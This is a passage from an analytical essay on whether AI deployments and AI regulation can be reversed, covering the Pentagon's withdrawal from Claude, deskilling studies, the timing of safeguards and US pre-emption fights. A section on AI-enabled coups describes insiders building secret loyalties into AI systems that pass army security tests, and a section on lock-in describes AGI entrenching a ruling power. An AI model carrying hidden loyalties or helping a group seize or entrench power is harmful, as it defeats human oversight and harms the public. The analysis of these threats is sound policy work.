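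These models disagree mostly because they describe different situations. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is closest to the row worth 8 in the first table, Gans's to the row worth 0, and Guerreiro and colleagues' to the row worth 10. Someone choosing between them for a particular use of AI would need to know how people find out about its harms and whether they could stop using it.

For structural risks, none of these ways of learning looks reliable. A laboratory test cannot include a whole tax system, and Gans himself doubts that such tests can show how people will adjust to a technology once it is widespread. A pilot in one district could show whether an AI system decides welfare claims correctly, and perhaps how quickly caseworkers forget how to decide them by hand. But the state would still depend on its taxpayers everywhere else, so the pilot would miss the harm that worries Kulveit and colleagues.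 Even wide use might mislead people for a while. If wages rose early in automation and collapsed only later, quiet years would provide much less reassurance than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

A single country can also learn by waiting and watching the countries that go first. This learning doesn't depend on its own use of AI, so waiting may well be worth it. But if every country waited, there would be nothing to watch.

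### Delaying the rules

Delaying AI and delaying its regulation are close to opposite policies. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) made the option-value case for delaying regulation. He argued that a regulator holds something like a financial option, because it can act now or keep its authority in reserve. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so its benefits should outweigh that loss. Waiting lets regulators find out where the problems are. Meanwhile, they can draw on more than 500 existing US federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, as well as federal powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

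This argument holds only if rules are hard to reverse, because passing an easily reversed rule would give up no flexibility. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accepts in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs can be irreversible, for instance when people invest in equipment that has only one use. A bank that rebuilds its software to comply with an AI rule doesn't get the money back if the legislature later repeals the rule.

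Rules also go out of date. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how European Union lawmakers drafting the AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day, which then changed. They began with rules for finished applications. When general-purpose models became more important, they added duties based on how much computation went into training a model. Developers then found that models gave better answers if they did more computation while answering, which a threshold based on training doesn't capture. Leicht concluded that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He still supported modest measures such as transparency rules, and he opposed a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for years, which the US Senate had just rejected by 99 votes to 1.

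Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give a similar example from California. A 2024 bill that never became law would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Updating the threshold would have required a new law. But Winter and Bullock point out that a ban on state rules would also have been hard to reverse. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would probably have been slow to lift the ban or replace it with federal rules.

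The European Union has since partly tested how easily legislators can revise an ambitious early law. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also added new bans, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery.

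Postponing an early law is probably easier than redesigning it, though, and these duties had not yet started. Winter and Bullock had noted in April that the Act leaves some details for officials to update but fixes its core definitions. For instance, some duties apply to individual models and not to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. Postponing the high-risk duties does not settle that. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 also could not recover what they had spent.

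Rinehart is right that waiting to regulate has option value too, but he leaves out that companies keep deploying AI while a regulator waits, whereas the land in Arrow and Fisher's problem stays wild while its owner waits. In the two-period example, delaying regulation means choosing wide deployment, which is worth 6 + 12r, where r is the chance that a later rule can still undo the harm. If r is high, Rinehart's advice is better than any of the cautious options. But r falls as firms and agencies come to depend on AI, for the same reasons that rescuing technology B became more expensive in Arthur's market, and it may fall further if those who gain from AI can block the later rule. Regulating therefore tends to get harder with delay, whereas a share option usually lets its owner buy at a fixed price.

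### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock propose a way to delay most rules without letting r fall so far, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Their case assumes that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that governments will have to oversee it in some way because of its military uses, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

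Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals are about information and staff. They want companies to report on their most advanced models to a government office that can keep the details secret, and to publish what they safely can. Employees who warn the government about serious dangers would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would test models themselves, hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Regulators could also update key definitions without a new law.

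These measures would cost AI companies little. Under a reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock want governments to be willing to spend almost without limit on such measures, because even a 5% chance of improving a transition this large would justify the money. By the same logic, an expensive restriction on AI could be worth imposing if it had a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. They resist that conclusion because they doubt restrictions would lower the risk overall and expect most new technologies to do more good than harm, but one can't determine from option value whether they are right.

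The two-period example shows why capacity could be valuable. If better-prepared regulators raised the chance of a successful withdrawal from 20% to 70%, the value of deploying now would rise from 8.4 to 14.4.

That calculation assumes somebody notices the harm in time. If there is only an even chance of that, the same improvement is worth 3. Winter and Bullock answer four objections: that regulators with new powers will overuse them, that flexible rules are less democratic, that governments may abuse their capacity, and that private bodies could do the job. They do not list the possibility that a capable regulator will fail to recognize when to act. When Bullock (2026) published a shorter version in July, one reader commented that deciding when to exercise the option was the harder problem.

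Knowing when to act is especially hard for structural risks. In the example, everybody learns the truth between the two periods. But if a state slowly stops depending on its taxpayers, there might never be a moment when the need for rules is obvious. Leicht looked for signals that governments could use to decide when to act and found none that he trusted. Nobody can tell from a data centre what kind of AI its owner will run there next year. Figures on jobs and growth are more informative, but they may arrive too late.

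Winter and Bullock's proposals would also produce information mainly about models and the companies that build them. Safety tests of a model show almost nothing about where a government's revenue comes from. To keep options open on structural risks, finance ministries and statistics offices would need new capacity as well, including the ability to measure AI's share of the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues suggested.

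Capacity can also disappear, so a government that builds it and then waits is relying on its successors to maintain it. The reporting rule would have been one of the few ways for the US government to learn about the most advanced models, but officials dropped it after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

To address the problem of noticing, Winter and Bullock suggest laws that take effect only when a condition set in advance is met. Leicht doubts these would work, because a vague condition leaves companies unsure what the law requires, while a precise one gives them a reason to train a model to do badly on the test that would trigger it. He also thinks politicians get little credit for passing a law that has no immediate effect.

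A fixed decision date avoids part of this difficulty. Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator doesn't have to recognise a crisis, because it has to make a decision when the test ends. The welfare ministry could likewise buy its AI system under a five-year authorisation that lapses unless the legislature renews it. Legislators would then have to look at the evidence even without a crisis. But they couldn't realistically let the authorisation lapse if the ministry had no caseworkers left by then, so the authorisation would also have to require the ministry to keep some.

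## Judging whether a deployment can be reversed

A five-year authorisation would give the legislature a right to withdraw the welfare ministry's AI system, but would not ensure that the ministry could work without it. Estimating r, the chance that withdrawal works, requires examining what withdrawal would involve.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) points out that some effects fade once people stop sustaining them, while others last until somebody undoes them. Caseworkers who have left won't return on their own, so reversing the ministry's deployment depends almost entirely on deliberate effort.

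### The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to start removing Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. The department had been using it to analyse intelligence, help plan operations and write software. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February President Trump said he would shut the company out of the federal government. Ma (2026) reported that he gave the Pentagon six months because few other AI companies could operate in classified settings. A memo described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* extended the order to contractors' defence work and allowed exemptions only for critical activities with no viable alternative.

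Even the formal right to withdraw was in dispute. Anthropic sued, and according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a California judge sided with the company in August over the wider federal restrictions. In September, however, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's own exclusion of the company.

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but staff then had to disconnect each integration separately, get the replacement through security reviews and learn its typical mistakes. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of a security contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. An official said some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

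The whole exit took about seven months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved. The department confirmed the end of all use more than a month after its August deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also said it was embedded in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, although Michael had said that Maven moved off Claude months earlier.

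This was in some ways an easy deployment to reverse, because the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, on top of software that already existed, and rival models were available. But the war with Iran began the day after the order.

But the Pentagon only changed suppliers. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael concluded that the earlier mistake had been to rely on one model. An official told Vincent that staff could no longer submit work without running it through AI at least once. The Pentagon now depends less on any single company, but it may be no better able to work without AI. For gradual disempowerment, dependence on AI itself matters more, because people lose their economic role whichever company's model replaces them.

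### Six things to check

Anyone assessing a deployment should therefore ask whether another supplier could replace the current one and whether people could do the work without AI. Six components matter for both questions.

**Technical exit** covers data, interfaces and suppliers. The ministry needs to be able to export its records in a form that other software can read, and to know what its staff have built on top of the system. It could test this by exporting a month of records, asking a rival supplier to process a sample, and timing how long the first usable decision takes. It could then repeat the test with ordinary case-management software and no AI model.

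**Retained human skill** is what staff can still do by themselves. The ministry could have caseworkers process a sample of real claims without the system, then compare their speed and accuracy with figures from before it was introduced. It has to collect those figures before the switch because it can't recreate them afterwards. People's results with AI are a poor measure of this skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants in a logic-puzzle experiment systematically performed better with AI than they then did alone.

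**Organisational fallback** means having enough people, procedures and authority to handle the full workload without the system. A ministry whose staff pass a skill test may still lack it. Suppose the ministry receives 10,000 claims a week and has kept 100 caseworkers, who can each decide 30 a week by hand. If it switches the system off, 7,000 claims a week go undecided. If hiring and training more staff takes 26 weeks, 182,000 claims will be waiting when they start. A timed exercise in which one district office works without the system for several weeks would reveal such a shortage. A one-day exercise probably would not, because staff can work late and postpone their other tasks for a day.

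**Contracts and sunk cost** are easier to examine, since the ministry's lawyers can check the notice period, the exit fee and who owns the data before anyone signs. Money already spent is gone whether the ministry keeps the system or not, so it shouldn't affect the decision, though officials who approved the purchase may find it hard to write off. A costed exit plan, updated every year, would give the ministry a more useful figure, the amount it would still have to spend to go back.

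A deployment is harder to reverse when third parties have come to rely on the system. The ministry could keep a register of the courts, banks and hospitals that use the system's output, and ask each one how long it would need to adapt to its removal. Claimants who like the faster service may also protest at losing it.

**Time to restore the old way** follows from the other five. If rebuilding the software takes six months and training caseworkers takes twelve, the ministry can do both at once and finish in a year. If everyone who could train them has retired, it has to find trainers first. The ministry should then compare the total time with how quickly the harm would grow. Running an exercise is better than asking for an estimate, because estimates can just as easily be too short as too long. A contractor expected certification alone to take the Pentagon 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon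 finished the whole process in about seven.

Withdrawal can be unlikely to succeed even when each component it depends on is likely to hold up. If it works only when all of the first five components hold up, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, then r is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the two-period example, that is just below the level at which wide deployment becomes better than a pilot. In practice the failures would tend to occur together, since a single budget cut can remove both the skilled staff and the spare capacity. That makes r higher than 33%, but never higher than the chance that the weakest component holds up.

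### Do people lose the skill?

Retained skill is the component that researchers have studied most directly, and their results conflict. In the best-known study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to point out growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its arrival with those done without it in the three months after. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

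Zhou is cautious about this result. The study was observational, it is unclear how all the patients in the later group were selected, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The share of men also rose from 38% in the earlier group to 45% in the later one, but doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference would have hidden a decline rather than caused one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. It found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

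A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), is closer to a real withdrawal. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
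| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.76 to 1.12 times the odds before (95% confidence interval). In the Polish study, the equivalent ratio was 0.69 after adjusting for differences between patients. A lasting loss that large therefore looks unlikely among these experienced doctors, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

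The studies also differ in timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear over time once people stop using the software, which would be encouraging for anyone planning a withdrawal. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, too few to conclude much about them individually.

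Results from experiments outside medicine are also mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and AI helped weak participants pass that filter. In a second experiment, everyone first took a test without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. Participants who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may not be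 an effect of the AI.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no such loss among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants answered an email about a business problem, some with AI, and then took a follow-up test without it. Those who had used AI did no worse than the control group, and the less educated AI users did slightly better than less educated people in the control group. But the follow-up asked about the problem they had just worked on, while Liu and colleagues set new problems, so participants could have remembered their answers without learning how to solve other problems.

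These sessions took around 20 minutes or less, so they are weak evidence about a caseworker who has used AI for five years. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 affected people in their ordinary work. According to Cruces and colleagues, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that more experienced software developers increased their productivity lead over less experienced ones after the ban, plausibly because they had learned to program without the tool. If so, an organisation gradually loses its ability to go back to working without AI as these people retire, even if they forget nothing. The ministry should probably worry more about new recruits who have never decided a claim by hand than about rusty caseworkers, who might recover with practice.

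### Four decisions compared

The table below applies the six components to four decisions. The entries are rough judgements about a typical case some years after the decision, assuming nobody made a special effort to keep it reversible.

| | Chatbot in customer service | AI triage of welfare claims | AI-written code in critical systems | Release of open model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exit | Easy: send customers to staff | Moderate: move records and rebuild procedures | Hard: the code stays after the tool goes | Impossible: copies run without the developer |
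| Human skill | Common and quick to teach | Scarce once caseworkers leave | Engineers exist, but few know this code | Cannot bring copies back |
| Fallback | Hire staff or use a call centre | Too few people for the full workload | An older version, if it still works | None |
| Contracts and sunk cost | Usually small | Large and spread over years | Mainly the cost of rewriting | New licence terms may not reach existing copies |
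| Third parties | Few | Courts, banks and hospitals | Every system connected to the code | Anyone who has a copy |
| Time to restore | Weeks or months | A year or more | Possibly years | Never, though effects may fade |

The chatbot is the easiest to withdraw, mostly because other firms still employ people who do the same job. Withdrawing it would be harder if every firm replaced its staff at once. A company could test whether it can still manage without its chatbot by sending all customers to human staff for a week and measuring waiting times and complaints.

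In triage, the AI system sorts the claims and decides which ones caseworkers see first. This gives caseworkers more practice than full automation would. The ministry could give them still more by sending a random tenth of claims straight to them, bypassing the system. With the figures used above, that is 1,000 claims a week, or full-time work for about 33 caseworkers. Those claims might take longer, but the ministry would also find out whether the system was sorting the others properly.

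An organisation can stop using an AI coding tool in an afternoon and still depend on the code it produced. Military Times reported that Maven used workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so removing the model did not by itself replace them. For critical systems, it matters whether engineers can understand and repair the code without AI. A manager could test this by planting a fault in a test copy and timing the repair. If the engineers can't fix it in time, the organisation needs either better documentation or a simpler system that can take over.

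Releasing a model's weights is the clearest example of a deployment that can't be reversed. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can delete the original files and ask websites to do the same, but it can't delete private copies or make their owners install a safer version. Testing the model after the release is too late to help. The developer could instead offer the model through its own servers first, where it can still cut off access, and publish the weights later if it finds no serious problem. This preserves option value, but it delays the benefits to people who need their own copy.

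An irrevocable release may not have permanent effects. If another developer would have published a similar model three months later, much of the release's effect could be gone by then. People may also stop using the old model when better ones appear. But some effects can last longer. A model that can help someone carry out an attack will still be able to do so in ten years, unless defences have improved.

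Open weights can also make other deployments easier to reverse. A ministry with its own copy can move it to a different hosting company, and the developer can't switch it off, although this doesn't bring back the caseworkers the ministry has lost. The same release can reduce the ministry's dependence on a supplier while removing society's ability to recall the model.

### Why adoption figures are not enough

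Whether a deployment can be reversed depends on what people could do if they had to stop using the AI. People often judge how embedded AI has become from figures that only measure use, such as the number of firms that tell the US Census Bureau they use it, the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, or the share of code that AI writes. A million people might use a chatbot every day to polish emails that they could write well themselves. A payments office with no remaining manual procedure would barely affect these figures, though its failure could leave a whole region without benefits.

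Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. High adoption is still a reason to check more closely whether a deployment can be reversed, because third parties adapt to a widely used system and fewer people practise the old way. For instance, the share of code written by AI would be more informative alongside the share that engineers have recently repaired without AI. The Census Bureau could also ask firms how long they could keep operating if their AI systems stopped tomorrow, and when they last tried working without them.

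## Whether safeguards must come before AI-empowered actors can block them

Safeguards for human influence are the rules and institutions that keep people able to steer the economy, the state and culture. Several writers expect that as AI spreads, people who want to restrict it will lose power to those who profit from it. A safeguard that could pass today might therefore fail in ten years, however strong the evidence for it had become. Similarly, a ministry that knew exactly how to go back to working without AI might never do it if nobody had the power to insist.

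### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with ordinary politics. A reform that hurts a powerful group usually passes only if its supporters can make refusing it worse for that group than accepting it. For example, a union that wants a shorter working day can shut down the factory by striking.

Most people's leverage of this kind comes from being able to withhold their labour, taxes, military service and consent (the everyday cooperation a government needs to carry out its orders). Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, call labour the main lever for most people. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that states and companies look after ordinary people largely because their income and power depend on those people. They accept that Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth also made states treat people better, but think most accounts underrate these incentives.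 The "intelligence curse" is their name for the loss of these incentives once states and companies earn their income from AI.

The next premise is that AI weakens each kind of leverage. Drago and Laine expect large office-based firms to stop hiring juniors, then lay off the juniors they have, and then lay off increasingly senior staff. Strikes and tax revolts would lose their force. An army of machines would have no conscripts who could desert, and a government that ran its offices with AI would need less cooperation from clerks.

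AI would also let opponents of reform buy more with their money. Rich people struggle to hire talented people, because the best are hard to identify and often care more about their own projects than about pay. If an AI system were as good as the best lawyer, anyone who could afford the computing power could run copies of it.

If all this is right, a safeguard that comes up for a vote later will have stronger opponents and weaker supporters.

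The premise about leverage is the most doubtful, because it largely leaves out votes. Retired people do hardly any paid work and no military service, yet many democracies spend generously on them because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that their votes count only because officials, police and soldiers carry out the results of elections and might disobey a leader who ignored those results. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to those jobs. Replacing the people who do them would threaten human influence more than mass unemployment would.

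The premise that AI weakens people's leverage is a forecast. Drago and Laine say that regulation, unions and high costs could slow automation, and they call firms with no human staff their most speculative scenario. They also think people can avoid the intelligence curse. Their proposals include defences against AI-enabled attacks, partly because fear of such attacks leads people to demand central control of AI. An early safeguard that prevented catastrophes by putting all advanced AI under one agency could give that agency the power to block later reforms.

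### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider the most extreme loss of leverage. People who seize a state by force have always needed others to cooperate. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

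Davidson and colleagues describe three ways around this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that person alone. Insiders at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that later pass the army's security tests. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could stop the group. The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose include audits for secret loyalties, several independent suppliers for critical systems, and wider access to the most capable models.

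Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup needs a culprit, so it is partly a misuse risk. It is also structural because AI replaces the people who could have refused to take part. Early action matters most for this risk. A legislature can require military AI to refuse unlawful orders while people still make up most of the army, but it can't do so after a coup, which might be the first clear evidence that the rule was necessary.

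Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI makes coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to agree to one, but programmers could build limits into an army's software that are stricter than any social norm among soldiers. Which effect is stronger would depend on who writes those limits and when.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In his essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill also describes how a temporary advantage could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. In that time they develop the means to stay for another 20, and in those 20 the means to stay for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their rule could then become irreversible well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, so safeguards would have to be in place before the first 10 years began.

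Escape velocity requires the risk of losing power to fall quickly from one term to the next, not just longer terms. If the leaders had a 90% chance of surviving each term, they would have only a 48% chance of surviving the first seven, which add up to 1,270 years, and they would eventually lose power. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each term, they would have about an 81% chance of ruling forever.

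MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can do, could make that possible. A dominant power could train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI control over police and military systems and store copies in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. As working copies learned and changed, the original could check that they still had the same goals. He compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

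Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. MacAskill thinks some treaties like this would benefit both sides. AI enforcement could protect safeguards as well as dictators, but it would also protect any mistakes in those safeguards. It requires developers to reliably give an AGI a goal and check that the AGI keeps it, which they cannot yet do.

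MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. That fall would make the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, about 18% smaller. He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his own judgement, not the result of a model. Two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100, so the estimate does not support a claim that people must settle everything in the next few years.

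### How likely a late reform would have to be

The two-period example can show when postponing a safeguard makes sense. As before, AI use yields 10 per period, with a 20% chance of −60 in period two. This time the government can adopt a safeguard that lowers the yield by 3 per period and prevents the loss while people keep using AI. Adopting it now yields 7 per period, or 14 in total.

A government that postpones the safeguard gets the full 10 in period one. If the AI is harmless, it gets 10 again. If harm appears, the government tries to pass the safeguard before the loss occurs. It succeeds with probability q and gets 7, and otherwise it gets −60. On average, postponing is worth

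10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (7q − 60(1 − q)) = 6 + 13.4q.

This is more than 14 only if q exceeds about 0.60.

A cheaper safeguard is harder to justify postponing:

| Cost per period | Value of adopting now | Postponing wins if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

The chance q is the probability that every necessary step succeeds. If there is a 70% chance that anyone notices the harm in time and an 80% chance that reformers then win the vote, q is 0.56, so postponing is the worse choice even though reformers would probably win once someone noticed the harm.

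However, an early safeguard may be the wrong one. If it has a 70% chance of working and nobody can repair it in time, adopting it now is worth 14 × 0.7 = 9.8. Postponing is then better if q exceeds 0.28, assuming that a safeguard designed later would work. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for cheap measures that would be useful under many forecasts, and weak for an expensive rule aimed at one AI design.

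If the blocking argument is right, q itself also falls over time. Nobody has measured q for any AI safeguard, but history gives some idea of how reforms fare against entrenched industries.

### Reforms that came late and still won

British factory law fits poorly with the claim that safeguards must come before powerful actors can block them. In 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed four inspectors to enforce the rule. In 1847 it limited women and young people in those mills to ten hours a day. Parliament passed these laws although the mill owners were rich and organised and the children and women had no vote. But the workers had allies, including landowning members of Parliament, some of whom resented the manufacturers for getting the tariffs on imported grain abolished in 1846.

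The people who gain from a reform may not need leverage themselves if someone else with power takes their side. AI could set powerful groups against each other. Banks, publishers or generals may have reasons to restrict AI companies even after ordinary workers have lost their bargaining power. But such allies pursue their own interests, and they could reach a deal with the AI companies that leaves everyone else out.

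The US government also overcame an entrenched opponent when it used antitrust law to break up Standard Oil. The company controlled about 90% of the country's oil refining in the 1880s. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Standard Oil was rich, but the federal government got most of its revenue from tariffs and taxes on alcohol and tobacco, and it did not need the company to run government offices.

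Tobacco took longer. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The largest companies settled with 46 states in 1998, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, and Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes only in 2009. Smoking fell from over 40% of American adults in the mid-1960s to under 15% by 2020.

These cases show that wealth alone does not let an industry block reform forever, but they are weaker evidence that waiting is safe. Forty-five years passed between the Surgeon General's report and the 2009 law, and millions of smokers died in that time. In the two-period example, a safeguard that passes after the loss is worth nothing. People also remember successful reforms better than failed ones, which makes q look higher than it was.

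The reforms also relied on people in jobs that AI might take over. Inspectors visited the mills, and judges broke up Standard Oil. In the tobacco case, a paralegal named Merrell Williams secretly copied thousands of pages of a cigarette company's internal documents, which helped show what the industry had known. An AI system doing the same job might not have leaked anything, so reformers could not count on such leaks. Whether an AI should ever leak documents is a separate question.

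### Commitments that came early and did not last

Adopting a safeguard early helps little if it is dropped before anyone needs it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when its models need stronger protections, used to include a pledge to pause development if those protections were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

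Anthropic could withdraw its own pledge, and competition gave it a reason to, so no outside opponent had to defeat it. The change has some merit, since a company may achieve little by pausing alone, but that was already true when Anthropic made the pledge.

Laws can also be weakened after they pass. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained that the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the change.

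In the two-period example, if a safeguard adopted early is repealed before period two, the government can try again, with chance q of passing it. Acting early is still better if the safeguard has at least a 43% chance of surviving when q is 0.3, or at least a 70% chance when q is 0.5.

A more serious objection is that anyone strong enough to block a new safeguard in ten years may also be strong enough to repeal an old one. Part of the answer is that a law, unlike a company's pledge, is usually harder to repeal than to block. An opponent can stop a bill in the US by winning in one chamber of Congress or persuading the president to veto it, but repealing a law normally requires winning in both chambers and getting the president's signature.

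The answer also depends on what the safeguard does. A rule that requires the welfare ministry to keep enough caseworkers preserves some of the leverage that would help people defend the rule, much more than a rule that only requires the ministry to publish a safety report. The blocking argument is therefore a stronger reason to hurry with the first kind of rule than with safeguards in general.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

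In the United States, opponents of AI rules are already trying to block future rules. State legislatures have passed most of the country's AI laws, and Congress can override those laws through pre-emption, the principle that federal law prevails over state law.

After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, that some states regulate business beyond their borders, and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. He also argued that American companies need freedom to innovate because the country is in a race with its adversaries. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their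 AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

The technology industry makes a more practical case for pre-emption. In a debate covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) pointed out that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He said that small companies might leave states where compliance was too difficult. The CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

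Conflicting state laws are a real problem, but solving it by banning state rules leaves Congress as the only route to a new safeguard. The effect on q depends on how broad the ban is and what Congress passes with it. A House draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called it the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption made the bill harmful overall as written.

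The FRONTIER Act, which two of the same sponsors introduced in July 2026, is narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports, and transparency about catastrophic risks. In return, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

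The bill defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The risk of a government slowly ceasing to need its taxpayers would not meet that definition. But the bill would leave states free to decide how their own agencies buy and use AI, so a state law requiring a welfare agency to keep human caseworkers would remain in force. Trump's order likewise directs officials to exempt state procurement rules when they draft a federal law, although it does not exempt those rules from its funding conditions.

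By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a pre-emption law. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, and the National Law Review judged that Congress had become far less likely to override the states. On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's ban into a floor, which would override only weaker state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on. Three days after her proposal, governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve state authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

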